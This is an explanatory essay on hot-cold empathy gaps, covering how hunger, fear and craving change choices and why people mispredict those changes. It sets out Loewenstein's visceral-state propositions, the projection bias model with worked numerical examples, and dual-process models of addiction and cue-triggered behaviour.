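# Hot-cold empathy gaps: how hunger, arousal, fear and craving change human choices, and why people fail to predict it

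## Hot and cold states, and what people get wrong about them

A hot-cold empathy gap is a mistake about what a person would want or do in a different bodily or emotional state. People who are calm and well fed misjudge how they would act if they were starving, frightened or craving a drug, and people who are starving or frightened misjudge what they will want once the feeling has passed. Psychologists and behavioural economists call a state "hot" when a feeling such as hunger or fear is strong and "cold" when it is weak or absent. Since the 1990s they have used the gap to explain relapse among former addicts, unprotected sex and many less serious mistakes.

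Suppose a man who has eaten nothing since breakfast goes to the supermarket on Sunday evening to buy food for the week. He buys two cheesecakes and twice his usual amount of cheese, and on Thursday most of it is still in the fridge. Hunger changed his choices, since after a good lunch he would have skipped the cheesecakes. It makes sense to want more food when hungry, but he misjudged how much he would want later in the week, and bought as though his Sunday appetite would last.

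A hot state such as hunger can change people's choices even when they predict its effects correctly. A shopper who knows her own weakness and brings a list still wants cheesecake more when she is hungry, but she correctly predicts that the wanting will fade. So evidence that choices change doesn't show that people misjudge the change, though writers on the subject often treat the two as the same. In *Out of Control*, the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein (1996) describes a 1984 study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women for a non-binding decision about anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority wanted to do without it, but most of them reversed their decision once they were in pain during labour, including women who had given birth before. Loewenstein concludes that experience does little to make future pain real to people. The study shows that pain changed the choice,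 but it is less clear whether the women had misjudged themselves. They were asked for a decision rather than a prediction, and a woman who has given birth before may well state a hope that she half expects to abandon.

### Visceral states

Hunger, thirst, sleepiness, sexual desire, pain, anger, fear and drug craving are among what Loewenstein calls visceral factors, or visceral states. He defines these as states that feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and change how much a person wants some things relative to others. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant even with no food in sight. It makes eating more attractive and also changes the appeal of unrelated activities, such as sex. Rain makes an umbrella more desirable, but it is not a visceral state because it is not a feeling. Loewenstein also counts some moods, such as depression, which directly reduces well-being and changes which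 activities seem worth doing.

Hunger affects what people want, as tastes do, and Loewenstein concedes that it could be treated as a taste "from a purely formal standpoint", but he argues that this hides too much. Visceral states directly affect how people feel. With his meals held constant, it is obvious whether a man would be better off hungry or sated, but not whether he would be better off liking jazz instead of opera. Visceral states also rise and fall within hours, in response to deprivation or cues such as the smell of food, without changing a person's lasting dispositions. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the changes usually last. Loewenstein adds that the brain regulates visceral states chemically but stores tastes in memory. Part of his evidence is that one drug, fluoxetine, seems to help with overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and addiction. This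 is weak evidence, since a drug can help with several disorders for different reasons. The argument from feeling is the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on brain science.

Hot and cold are the ends of a scale, and Loewenstein thinks the kind of behaviour changes as people move from cold to hot. A slightly sleepy person sensibly leaves work early. A very sleepy one turns off the alarm and sleeps in, even though he had wanted to get up. At the hot extreme, people no longer decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

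### Who misjudges whom

The gap can run in either direction, and the person misjudged can be oneself at another time or somebody else.

| Whom the judgment is about | Cold-to-hot: a calm person judges a hot state | Hot-to-cold: a person in a hot state judges a calm one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own future self | After a huge dinner a man announces that he will skip breakfast, then eats it as usual | A hungry shopper buys more than he will want on Thursday |
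| Own past self | Former prisoners cannot understand why going without sleep made them confess | A smoker in a craving cannot see why he threw his cigarettes away that morning |
| Other people | A relaxed teacher criticises a nervous student's talk too harshly | A parent, overheated from carrying a baby, assumes that the baby is hot too |

The smoker is a hypothetical example, and Loewenstein's discussion of memory covers only how calm people remember hot states. He draws one example from Irena Scherbakowa's interviews with victims of Stalin's terror. Some had betrayed friends after torturers made them stand in one position for hours or kept them from sleeping. The betrayals haunted them years later, perhaps because these methods seemed so mild in retrospect.

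Researchers have demonstrated hot-to-cold gaps less often than cold-to-hot ones, and they disagree about why. In *Predicting Hunger*, a field experiment on snack choices at work, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) suggest that hot-to-cold errors are rarer because people spend little time in hot states and are too absorbed in the present to make plans while in them. In *Changing Places*, a long review of the research, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) suspect that researchers choose to study these errors less, since addiction and sexual risk are mostly cold-to-hot problems. Both explanations could be true, and neither gives reason to think that hot-to-cold errors are small when they occur.

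Van Boven and colleagues propose that people predict someone else's reaction by first estimating how they themselves would react in the same situation, then adjusting for the ways the other person differs from them. Any error about themselves therefore carries over into their judgment of the other person. When the researchers gave people a story about three hikers stranded without food in Alaska and asked what the hikers felt, 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' place. The participants were students at a university known for its outdoor life, so this came easily to them. In a follow-up, 139 undergraduates read about either a man treated for testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth. On a scale from −3 to +3, men rated how far they had mentally traded places with the mother at 0.98, and women gave 1.27 for the cancer patient. Trading places was less common across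 the sexes, but both averages were above the scale's midpoint. These are people's own reports of how they thought, which are weak evidence for a mental process, and the review itself stresses how little access people have to what emotion does to their thinking.

That lack of access is also the review's explanation for the gaps. Emotion changes what people attend to, how near events seem, how they read an ambiguous face and what they feel inclined to do, and they notice little of this even while it is happening. Loewenstein puts more weight on memory. People can call up a tune or a face at will, but apparently not a pain. He cites a 1993 study in which Morley asked people to recall a painful event: 59% remembered at least something of how the pain had felt, the other 41% remembered nothing of it, and nobody reported feeling it again.

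This makes forecasts hard to score. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) imagine a woman who predicts that parenthood will bring her a happiness of 70 out of 100 and later reports 70. She may still feel that she had no idea what it would be like. A number doesn't convey what a feeling is like, so a study that compares numbers can miss the part of the feeling that changes behaviour. In an ice water experiment by Read and Loewenstein, people who had just felt the cold, had felt it a week earlier or had never felt it gave similar ratings of the pain. But they differed markedly in how much of it they would accept for money, and those who had never felt it were the most willing.

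How far experience closes the gap is disputed. In a 2022 Social Science Space interview, *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect*, Loewenstein said that however often people go through these swings, "it just seems we don't learn about this." That is too strong as a universal claim, since a shopper who brings a list has learned something. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) argue that people more often overestimate their emotional reactions to future events, an error they call the impact bias, and they regard the cold-to-hot error, in which people underestimate their future feelings, as the exception. The same person can make both errors. A man can overestimate how happy a promotion will make him and still underestimate how badly he will want a cigarette on Friday night.

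The idea is older than its name. In 1759, Adam Smith described a man in the grip of passion who trembles as he breaks rules he had resolved in his cool hours to keep. Smith also held that we can picture another man's suffering on the rack only by imagining our own. In a 1996 essay, Loewenstein joined these ideas, describing an "empathic gulf" between people and claiming that virtually the same gulf separates a person from her own past and future pains. Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto then used the phrase "Hot/cold intrapersonal empathy gaps" in the title of a 1998 working paper, cited by Read and van Leeuwen. "Empathy" here means the ability to put oneself in someone's shoes, including one's own at another time, rather than kindness.

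### Changes of state and changes of plan

Economists describe choices with utility, a number attached to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. Utility is state-dependent if it also depends on the person's condition. One can write it as u(c, s), the value of outcome c to someone who consumes it in state s. A preference reversal occurs when a person picks A over B in one state and B over A in another.

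Two states matter when a person buys something ahead of time. The deciding state is the one he is in while choosing, and the consumption state is the one he will be in when he uses what he bought. The supermarket shopper was hungry when he chose his food on Sunday, but he ate it on an ordinary Thursday evening. If he wants to enjoy his food, only his state on Thursday should affect his choice, but his hunger on Sunday affected it too. Economists have a formal version of this error, projection bias, in which a person predicts his future tastes as a mixture of his true future tastes and his present ones.

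People can also abandon their plans out of impatience alone, without any change in hunger or fear. Abandoning an earlier plan without having learned anything new is called dynamic inconsistency. Read and van Leeuwen give an example in which a healthy option yields 25 units of utility in the period when a person receives it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy option yields 100 in each. Suppose she counts everything after the present moment at half its value. If she chooses for right now, the healthy option is worth 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + ½ × 100 = 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. If she chooses a period ahead, she halves everything, so the healthy option is worth ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 and the unhealthy one ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, and she plans to eat the healthy one. When the time comes, she will change her mind and take the unhealthy option.

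People can also change their choices without having misjudged themselves. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang because he knew how his wishes would change. A smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette knows how strong the desire is, because he feels it as he promises. Read and van Leeuwen therefore measure the empathy gap by comparing choices made in advance for the same later moment, some by people already in the state they will be in then and others by people in a different state. They don't use the difference between what people plan and what they later take, because it mixes impatience with misjudgment.

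Loewenstein suspects that theorists blame impatience for much of the behaviour that visceral states cause. If the women in the childbirth study had simply given too much weight to the near future, he argues, some of them should have changed their minds as the date approached, but none did so before labour started. This is a fair argument that impatience isn't the whole explanation, though one study of non-binding decisions is limited evidence for it.

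Ulysses's rope is a commitment, a way of giving up an option in advance so that he could not choose it later. Other commitments include putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom and taking Antabuse, a drug that makes a person ill if he drinks alcohol. Loewenstein notes that the cold-to-hot gap affects commitment in two opposite ways. A person who cannot feel tomorrow's misery readily arranges it, so he puts the clock across the room. But he may instead underrate how hard getting up will be and leave the clock by the bed.

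### One utility function or separate drives

A harder question is whether a visceral state only changes an input to one utility function, u(c, s), or switches on a separate drive. On the first view, the hungry man and the sated man have the same goals in different circumstances, just as someone wants a coat in January and not in July. On the second, hunger activates a drive, a motivational process with its own goal, which competes with other drives to control what the person does. The cheesecake then goes into the trolley because the drive for food won.

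How to regard a choice made in a hot state depends partly on whether the state is only an input to the decision or a drive that takes over. If it is only an input, a choice made in craving can be as much the person's own as one made in calm, and any mistake lies in predicting it. If a drive takes over, the choice may serve a goal the person does not otherwise hold, and limiting one's own options in advance looks more like restraining a rival.

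A preference reversal cannot show whether a person has one value function that depends on her state or separate drives that control her choices in different states. Say a woman picks water over crisps when she is thirsty and crisps over water when she is not. A single function could value water at 10 and crisps at 4 when she is thirsty, and water at 2 and crisps at 5 otherwise. Two drives could also explain her choices, with a drive to seek water controlling them when she is thirsty and a liking for salt controlling them the rest of the time. Whenever a person ranks a handful of options consistently in each state, a single function can reproduce her choices by numbering the options according to their rank in that state. That function will fit whatever the mind is actually doing, so only evidence beyond the reversal could tell the two accounts apart. Bad forecasts don't distinguish them either,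 because a person may misjudge how she would value the options in another state, or an inactive drive may have no influence on her forecast.

Loewenstein accepts parts of both views. He writes utility as a function of both consumption and the levels of visceral states, and he says that decision theory can accommodate these states. Yet he also claims that strong states affect behaviour directly, without deliberation. His most vivid example is a brain-surgery patient whom Pribram described. Asked at lunchtime whether she was hungry, she said no, and she turned down a steak. Minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When questioned again, she gave the same answers. The case suggests that a food-seeking process can run without a person's knowledge, but it involves a single patient with an injured brain, and surgery may have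 separated processes that work together in other people. It also fits poorly with Loewenstein's own definition, since she acted hungry but reported no hunger.

He does reject the idea that people contain a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self who bargain with each other. He points out that people reward and punish others, but nobody can punish a past self. The conflict is also lopsided, because the far-sighted self moves the alarm clock away from the bed, while the sleepy self almost never disables it to help tomorrow's sleepy self. These are good reasons to treat inner selves as a metaphor, but they don't count against the existence of drives, because a drive needs only a goal and some power over behaviour, and doesn't have to serve the same drive in the future.

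## One utility function with the bodily state as an input

The simplest way to bring hunger into a theory of choice is to add it to the list of things on which utility depends. Loewenstein does this in his 1996 essay. He begins with the economist's usual total, a sum of utility over time, and adds a second group of variables for the visceral states:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, aₜ₁, …, aₜₘ, t)

The x's are the amounts of n goods that a person consumes at time t. The a's are the levels of m visceral states at that time, such as hunger, which an experimenter might measure as hours without food. The t appears separately because people care less about things further in the future. Someone choosing between two plans for the week works out U for each and picks the plan with the higher value. Loewenstein assumes that this person knows every quantity in the formula, including how hungry they will be on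 Thursday.

Almost any behaviour fits this formula, since any state may change the value of any good by any amount. Loewenstein therefore gives a tighter version as well, in which each good has at most one state of its own:

U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t))

Here v₁ might be the value of a meal to someone with a given level of hunger, and v₂ the value of a drink to someone with a given level of thirst. The outer function u compares goods of different kinds, such as dining out and dancing. Each v rises with the amount of the good and falls with delay. The bodily state can raise or lower v, because hunger makes a solid meal better and an empty plate worse.

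In the tighter version, hunger can lead someone to give up an evening's dancing for dinner, but it can't change which of two dances she prefers. Loewenstein also expects a hungry person to become impatient only about food. She should choose between money now and more money later as a sated person would, provided she can't spend the money on food. This is a bold claim, and much easier to test than anything in the general formula.

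### Actual, desired and predicted value

Neither formula describes a mistake, since a person who eats more when she is hungry is doing what she should. To describe mistakes, Loewenstein distinguishes several values that a person can place on the same good. The actual value is the one her behaviour implies, and the desired value is the one she regards as in her own interest. A smoker who walks a mile through the rain for cigarettes while thinking she ought to have stayed at home gives them a high actual value and a low desired one. The predicted value is the one she expects beforehand to place on the good, and the remembered value is the one she recalls afterwards. Loewenstein uses these values to state seven propositions, which he calls tentative.

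| | Loewenstein's proposition | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The stronger a present state, the wider the gap between the actual and the desired value of the goods it bears on | Choice for now |
| 2 | States that lie in the future open little gap between the value people plan to give a good and the value they think right | Choice for later |
| 3 | If a state grows equally strong now and later, having the good now gains value relative to having it later | Choice between now and later |
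| 4 | A present state mildly affects choices for later, even if it will have passed by then | Choice for later |
| 5 | People underestimate how much a state will affect their own behaviour | Forecast |
| 6 | People forget how much a state affected them, so their past behaviour comes to puzzle them | Memory |
| 7 | The other six also hold when the second party is another person instead of oneself at another time | Choices for others and judgments of them |

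Most of the propositions are about choice. Only the fifth is about forecasting one's own behaviour, and the seventh extends it to forecasts of other people. Loewenstein gives two reasons why people forecast their own behaviour badly. First, visceral states are hard to foresee, because they depend on things like how recently one ate and who is smoking nearby. Second, people who do foresee the state can still fail to appreciate how it will affect them. In one study he cites, researchers told people about Milgram's experiments, in which most participants gave what they believed were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter insisted. Most of those who heard this still thought they would have refused.

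Suppose a person thinks a meal x′ under strong hunger and a meal x under mild hunger are equally worth having, so that vᵈ(x′, a′, 0) = vᵈ(x, a, 0), where vᵈ is desired value, a′ is the stronger hunger and 0 means "now". Loewenstein's Proposition 1 is that her behaviour will favour the meal under strong hunger: v(x′, a′, 0) > v(x, a, 0). An experimenter can observe v in her choices but can learn vᵈ only by asking her. Loewenstein considers Proposition 3 especially easy to test because it doesn't involve desired value. If a person is indifferent between a small lunch now and a bigger one tomorrow, making her hungrier on both days should make her prefer the lunch now.

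Proposition 4 doesn't fit his formulas. In both of them the value of Thursday's dinner depends on Thursday's hunger, so Sunday's hunger can't affect it. To include it, he suggests adding the present state as an input, so that the value of a later good becomes v(x, aₜ, t, a₀). His examples are people who fall ill, cancel their appointments for later in the week and are well again the next day, and people who choose delayed revenge though they know their anger will pass. He thought this effect was probably minor compared with the others, but seven years later it had become half of a formal theory.

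### Projection bias

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin concentrate on the forecasting error. They start with state-dependent utility, u(c, s), but their states go well beyond the visceral ones to include addiction, peer pressure and the standard of living a person is used to. They conclude from the evidence that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much. A sated person, for example, knows that she will want food more by the end of the afternoon but underestimates how much more.

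The simplest way to write this down is as a weighted average. Let s be the consumption state, s′ the deciding state, and ũ(c, s | s′) the value that a person now in s′ expects c to have for her in s. Then:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she forecasts correctly, and at α = 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose an office worker orders her food in advance. A snack is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is sated. An apple is worth 6 in both states, so she always forecasts its value correctly. Let α be 0.7. If she orders while sated for a time when she will be hungry, she values the snack at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than 6. She orders the apple, but later she wants the snack. If she orders while hungry for a time when she will be sated, she values the snack at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. She orders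 the snack, but later she wants the apple.

| State when ordering | State when eating | Forecast value of snack | Orders | Wants when the hour comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sated | Sated | 2 | Apple | Apple |
| Sated | Hungry | 4.4 | Apple | Snack |
| Hungry | Sated | 7.6 | Snack | Apple |
| Hungry | Hungry | 10 | Snack | Snack |

Each mistake lowers her utility by 4 units. The forecasts behind them are wrong by the same amount, 5.6, in opposite directions. So a single number, α, accounts for both the underestimate in Loewenstein's fifth proposition and the lingering hunger in his fourth, and the "minor" effect is now exactly as large as the other. Read and van Leeuwen found roughly this pattern when they let office workers choose snacks a week ahead.

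A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong order. With these values, the sated worker orders wrongly only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.4, she would value the snack for the hungry hour at 6.8 and correctly order it. Her order also depends on the alternative. If a cracker worth 4 in both states replaces the apple and α stays at 0.7, the sated worker still undervalues the snack at 4.4, but she correctly orders it. The hungry worker also orders the snack, for an hour when she will be sated and prefer the cracker. Anyone who saw only these orders would conclude that hungry people misjudge their sated selves and that sated people judge their hungry selves well, although the bias is equally strong in both. Studies that find errors in only one direction therefore don't necessarily show that the bias exists in only one direction.

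### What the person foresees

The model assumes a person who correctly predicts what states she will be in, including how her own choices will change them, but misjudges how those states will affect her tastes. Otherwise, she is the fully rational consumer of the textbooks. She discounts future utility at a constant rate and picks the plan with the highest total, but she calculates that total from forecasts that are partly wrong.

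People may not foresee their hunger so well, but Loewenstein and colleagues point out that it hardly matters whether they misjudge their hunger or its effect. If the value of a snack rises in proportion to hunger, the office worker's 4.4 could equally come from someone who knows what hunger does but expects to be only 30% as hungry as she will be. The two reasons Loewenstein gave for the error in 1996 therefore lead to the same orders. To separate them, an experimenter would have to ask people how hungry they expected to be.

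She is also unaware of her bias. If she knew about it, she could correct for it, as Bushong (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*. For example, a sated worker who knew that her α was 0.7, and noticed that she was forecasting 4.4 for a snack worth 2 to her now, could solve for the true value, (4.4 − 0.7 × 2) / 0.3 = 10.

Real people seem to be somewhere in between. In a longer draft of the same paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) allow that someone might know that she always buys too much when hungry and still do it each time, much as a procrastinator knows his habit and still puts off tasks. The advice "never shop on an empty stomach" would be pointless if nobody knew about the problem, and a person who follows it avoids much of the harm. But the draft also cites an experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning in which people acted as buyers' agents,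 bidding for an object that its owners were reluctant to sell. The agents bid too low at first, then raised their bids towards the most profitable level over five rounds of feedback. When the researchers introduced a different object of similar value, the bids started just as low and rose no faster. The agents had learned the price of one object but not that they tended to underestimate owners' prices.

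Because the person in the basic model is completely unaware that her later wishes may conflict with her present plans, she has no reason to restrict her own options. She would never tie herself to a mast or take Antabuse. The model therefore cannot explain commitment, which was one of the things that first made visceral states interesting to economists.

### When the bias leaves plans intact

Projection bias can make a person abandon her plans, but Loewenstein and colleagues prove in their 2002 draft that she will stick to them if the difference in value between any two options, u(c, s) − u(c′, s), is the same in every state. Her forecast of that difference is a weighted average of the true difference later and the difference now. If the two are equal, her forecast is correct, whatever α is and whatever state she is in.

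For example, if hunger instead raised the value of all food by the same 8 units, the snack would be worth 10 to the worker when she is hungry and 2 when she is sated, and the apple 14 and 6. While sated, she would undervalue both by 5.6, which is a large error. But she would still correctly forecast that the apple is worth 4 more than the snack, so she would order it and be glad she did. Her plan fails only if she misjudges how a state changes the difference in value between options.

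People can stick to a plan that was a bad idea. The draft gives the example of a student who takes up smoking, planning to quit when she graduates. If she underestimates how much smoking will harm her health but correctly predicts how badly she will crave cigarettes, she will quit on schedule, though she might have been better off never starting. If she underestimates the craving, she will probably still be smoking after graduation.

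Some states build up through a person's own choices, which can lead her to change her plans year after year. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a woman with 60 years to live who earns $1,000 for each year she works and enjoys her leisure after she retires. How much she enjoys spending depends on how it compares with the year before, and her α is 1, so she expects to stay accustomed to her current modest standard of living. In the first year she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. By the second she is used to $450, and she plans to work for 29 years and spend $484. In the third she plans to work for 30 years and spend $501. Each year she wants to spend a little more than she is used to and believes that this will always be enough, and she ends up working all 60 years. Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of this result because it depends on the assumption that people get used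 to money but never to leisure.

### Purchases that are hard to undo

Bushong applies the formula to a winter coat. Say the coat lasts 101 days and gives its owner 2 units of value on an average day but 5 on a bitterly cold one. If she buys it on a bitterly cold day, its total value is 5 + 100 × 2 = 205. But if her α is 0.7, she expects each remaining day to be worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, so she would pay up to 415. On a warm day, when the coat is worth nothing to her that day, she would pay at most 60 for something worth 200.

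If she had a single chance to buy, she would be about as likely to miss a good coat as to buy a bad one. But shops are open every day, and coats are harder to return than to buy. She buys a coat she shouldn't if she is too keen on just one day, but she misses a coat she should have bought only if she is too lukewarm every day. So a bias that pushes equally in both directions leads, on the whole, to too many purchases. The same paper also uses the model to argue that owners' reluctance to part with their possessions, which economists call the endowment effect, is larger than the pain of losing them justifies.

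In the first draft of the paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) analyze a similar asymmetry for people trying to quit an addictive drug. These people expect their current level of craving to last. A strong craving therefore discourages them from trying to quit, while a weak one leads them to make attempts that fail once the craving returns to its usual level. The model implies that these failed attempts are frequent.

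### Compared with present bias

Present bias is the impatience that breaks plans through delay alone, without any change of state. Loewenstein writes it as:

U = u(x₀) + γδu(x₁) + γδ²u(x₂)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, which shrinks value by the same proportion in each period, and γ is an additional factor, less than 1, that reduces the value of everything after the present. The woman who gave up her healthy plan counted everything later at half its value, so she had γ = ½ and δ = 1.

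Present bias doesn't change the office worker's advance orders, because she would eat the apple or the snack at the same hour, so γ shrinks both values equally. With γ = ½ and correct forecasts, she compares 5 with 3 for the hungry hour and orders the snack, then compares 1 with 3 for the sated hour and orders the apple, which is the right choice both times. Present bias matters when the options have their effects at different times, as when the snack is pleasant now and bad for her health later. Even then, present bias, unlike projection bias, should not make her order for next week depend on how hungry she is while ordering, because she correctly foresees how hungry she will be.

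The two biases also differ in the direction of regret. Someone with present bias makes virtuous plans and then gives in to whatever pays off soonest. Someone with projection bias can err that way, but she can also order the snack while hungry and later find she would have preferred the apple.

These differences affect what would help. If the problem is present bias, having people choose early is enough, because a shopper who orders on Sunday for Thursday delivery isn't facing an immediate temptation. If she is hungry on Sunday and projects that hunger onto Thursday, the delay doesn't help, and she needs a chance to change the order after dinner. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss mandatory cooling-off periods for this reason in their first draft, with car buyers excited by a dealer among their examples. They add that dealers who understand the bias will put too much effort into exciting buyers,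 and that a compulsory wait would reduce their incentive to do so.

In 1996 Loewenstein objected that present bias explains too little about *which* things tempt people. Cookie shops blow the smell of baking into the shopping mall, and a theory based only on delay can't explain the effect of smells. He also cites Mischel's studies of children, who could wait for the experimenter to return and get a better prize, or ring a bell to call him back early and get a lesser one. They found it harder to wait with either prize in front of them, even the better one. If they had only been weighing a small prize now against a large one later, seeing the large one should have helped. A photograph of it did help, presumably because it reminded them of the reward without making them hungrier. This is good evidence that appetite, as well as delay, affects patience. It isn't evidence of projection bias, because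 the children were choosing for the present and weren't asked to predict anything.

One person can easily have both biases, and the model allows for this, but they have different implications for her true interests. Under projection bias, her preferences are consistent and she makes errors about them, so there is a right answer to what she should have ordered. Under present bias, her preferences change over time, so someone has to decide whether to count the ones she had when planning the meal or the ones she has when eating it.

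### The limits of the model

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the model yields no predictions until researchers specify how a person's true tastes change from state to state. Researchers can learn little from a single choice, because at any one moment the person behaves like a rational person with slightly odd preferences. To find α, they need a comparison like Read and van Leeuwen's, or a case in which someone breaks a plan and impatience can be ruled out as the cause.

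The appendix to the 2002 draft acknowledges that a single α is too restrictive. It forces someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to be as bad at imagining thirst as she is at imagining cocaine addiction, which is hardly plausible given how often she has been thirsty. The appendix therefore gives a version with a separate α for each state. That version works only if the states affect utility independently and their effects add up, so it can't handle a person whom hunger bothers more when she is tired. Both versions also make the error equally large in both directions, so neither can represent a person who predicts her hungry tastes well when sated but her sated tastes badly when hungry, a possibility the draft mentions.

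Their most general definition can, because it requires only that a person's forecasts lie somewhere between her present tastes and her true future ones, and that they get worse the further her present state is from the future one. They concede that they know of no evidence that directly supports the second requirement, and they include it because it seems natural. A definition this general doesn't give exact predictions. It implies only that the sated worker expects the snack to be worth something between 2 and 10, which isn't enough to predict whether she orders the apple.

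Even this definition assumes that people predict the direction of the change correctly. The authors know of one likely exception. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it.

The formula also doesn't account for people who give in to a craving while knowing it will harm them. This is a larger omission, and it gets little attention in the paper. When someone decides and consumes in the same state, the formula gives the correct value, whatever α is. A hungry person who eats a snack on the spot is therefore right about the snack, and someone who takes heroin while craving it is right about what the dose is worth to him at that moment. He can be wrong only about what comes afterwards. But in his 1996 essay, Loewenstein retells the case of Charlie T, a former heroin addict described by the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein. After a long time without the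 drug, Charlie T felt an irresistible craving and rushed out to find some, knowing that this was disastrous for him.

The model can explain Charlie's choice if craving made his later, calmer life seem worth less than it would be, as it might have, so that he preferred the heroin. But he knew better at the time, and the model implies that he should have thought he was doing the right thing. Loewenstein's first proposition does cover him, but only by giving him two valuations of the same dose at the same moment, one that he acts on and another that he would defend if asked. That is hard to reconcile with a single utility function.

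## Separate drives switched on by the state, and how to tell the two accounts apart

Charlie T's relapse is easier to explain if craving activated a separate drive to get heroin, which controlled what he did without changing what he thought best. Loewenstein's four reasons for distinguishing visceral states from tastes are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Hunger can feel bad, come and go within hours and have its own brain chemistry, and still be only an input to one utility function. Feeling cold is also unpleasant and passes quickly, but we can explain why people put on coats without a separate drive.

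Loewenstein's extreme cases are better evidence. He argues that as a visceral state intensifies, people will give up almost any amount of other things for a little of whatever relieves it. He cites Gawin's 1991 report that cocaine addicts on a binge stop caring about food, sleep, money, the people they love and even survival. In a 1954 study by Olds and Milner, animals that could electrically stimulate the reward centres of their brains preferred this to food, water and sex, and some kept going until they collapsed or died. Loewenstein finds it hard to see a rational decision here, but a single utility function can assign an enormous value to stimulation, and an animal presumably doesn't foresee its own death. These cases show how strong wanting can become, but not whether it works through a separate process.

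Phobias are harder to fit into a single function, because people with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless and still can't act on that knowledge. But a man who leaves a party to get away from a spider is escaping real terror, which may be worse than missing the party.

Loewenstein thinks that decision theory works best for people in cold states, and that the drive theories of Freud and the behaviourists work better for people in very hot ones. He says behaviourism declined because it couldn't make sense of deliberate choice, and asks whether decision theory will decline too if it ignores visceral states. He expected some compromise to win. Economists had already tried one. Shefrin (2025) calls the 1981 model he built with Richard Thaler, which has a "planner" and a "doer" inside each person, the first formal two-system model of individual choice in economics.

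### Models with more than one system

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that a drug user is in one of two modes. In the cold mode he decides whether to take the drug by weighing its effects, as he would with anything else. In the hot mode he takes it whatever his preferences are. A cue, such as the smell of smoke, can switch him from cold to hot. This is more likely the more he has used the drug before, and it also depends on how he lives and on luck.

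The user in this model understands his weakness and manages it. Suppose a former smoker would enjoy an evening in a bar 5 units more than an evening at home, and that smoking again would leave him 20 units worse off. If the chance that a cue makes him smoke is 40% in the bar and 10% at home, the bar is worth 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3 and home is worth 0 − 0.1 × 20 = −2, so he stays at home. He forecasts perfectly and still smokes on one evening in ten, whereas under projection bias people make mistakes because they forecast badly.

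Bernheim and Rangel argue that evidence from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice supports their assumptions. In a plainer account, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they describe drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue. Smoking a cigarette could therefore be either, and someone who only sees the smoker light it can't tell which.

Pennesi (2020), in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior*, makes the switch gradual. A person has a cold self with utility u and a hot self with utility v. A cue of intensity θ, such as an advertisement of a certain size, gives the hot self a share φ(θ) of the decision:

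u_θ = (1 − φ(θ))u + φ(θ)v

The hot self's share is 0 without a cue and 1 when the cue is at its most intense. Suppose an ordinary caffeinated drink is worth 0.5 to both of a shopper's selves, and a new energy drink is worth 0 to her cold self and 1 to her hot one. If a small poster gives the hot self a share of 0.3, the energy drink is worth 0.3 and she buys the ordinary one. If a larger poster raises the share to 0.6, she buys the energy drink. When the share jumps straight from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the model comes close to Bernheim and Rangel's two modes. But Pennesi doesn't assume that hot choices are mistakes. For example, people may give to charity because they saw a photograph of a starving child, and not regret it.

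Pennesi prefers to think of the two selves as regions of the brain. But u_θ is also a single utility function with the cue as its state, so someone can accept all of its predictions about choice without believing in two selves. The formula implies that a person can switch between two options at most once as a cue intensifies. If someone bought the ordinary drink with no poster, the energy drink with a small poster and the ordinary drink again with a huge one, that would refute the formula. Those choices would still be consistent with an unrestricted state-dependent function, which can take any value at any intensity.

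These models leave out the contest between hot and cold sides that psychologists had already described. *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification* (1999) sets an emotional "go" system against a slow, reflective "know" system. *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation* (Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein, 2015) turns such a contest into a formal model. Deliberation assesses options against a person's broader goals, affect covers emotions and other motivational states, and the two interact to produce behaviour. In an earlier version, *The Heat of the Moment* (Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2007), affect acts first, and deliberation can then override it with willpower. Willpower runs down with use, so people who have to watch every small expense may later give in more easily to cheap temptations.

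Suppose an office worker's deliberation favours an apple over a snack by 3 units, her appetite favours the snack by 4, and overriding each unit of appetite takes h units of effort. She eats the apple as long as 4h is less than 3, which means h is below 0.75. After a day of hard decisions, h may rise above 0.75, and then she eats the snack. If she is so hungry that her appetite favours the snack by 8, she eats it once h passes 0.375.

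For any given h and level of hunger, her choices still follow one number for each food, its value to deliberation plus h times its value to appetite. The second process shows up in the effort she makes, because eating the apple takes 4h of effort when the snack is in front of her and none when no snack has been put out.

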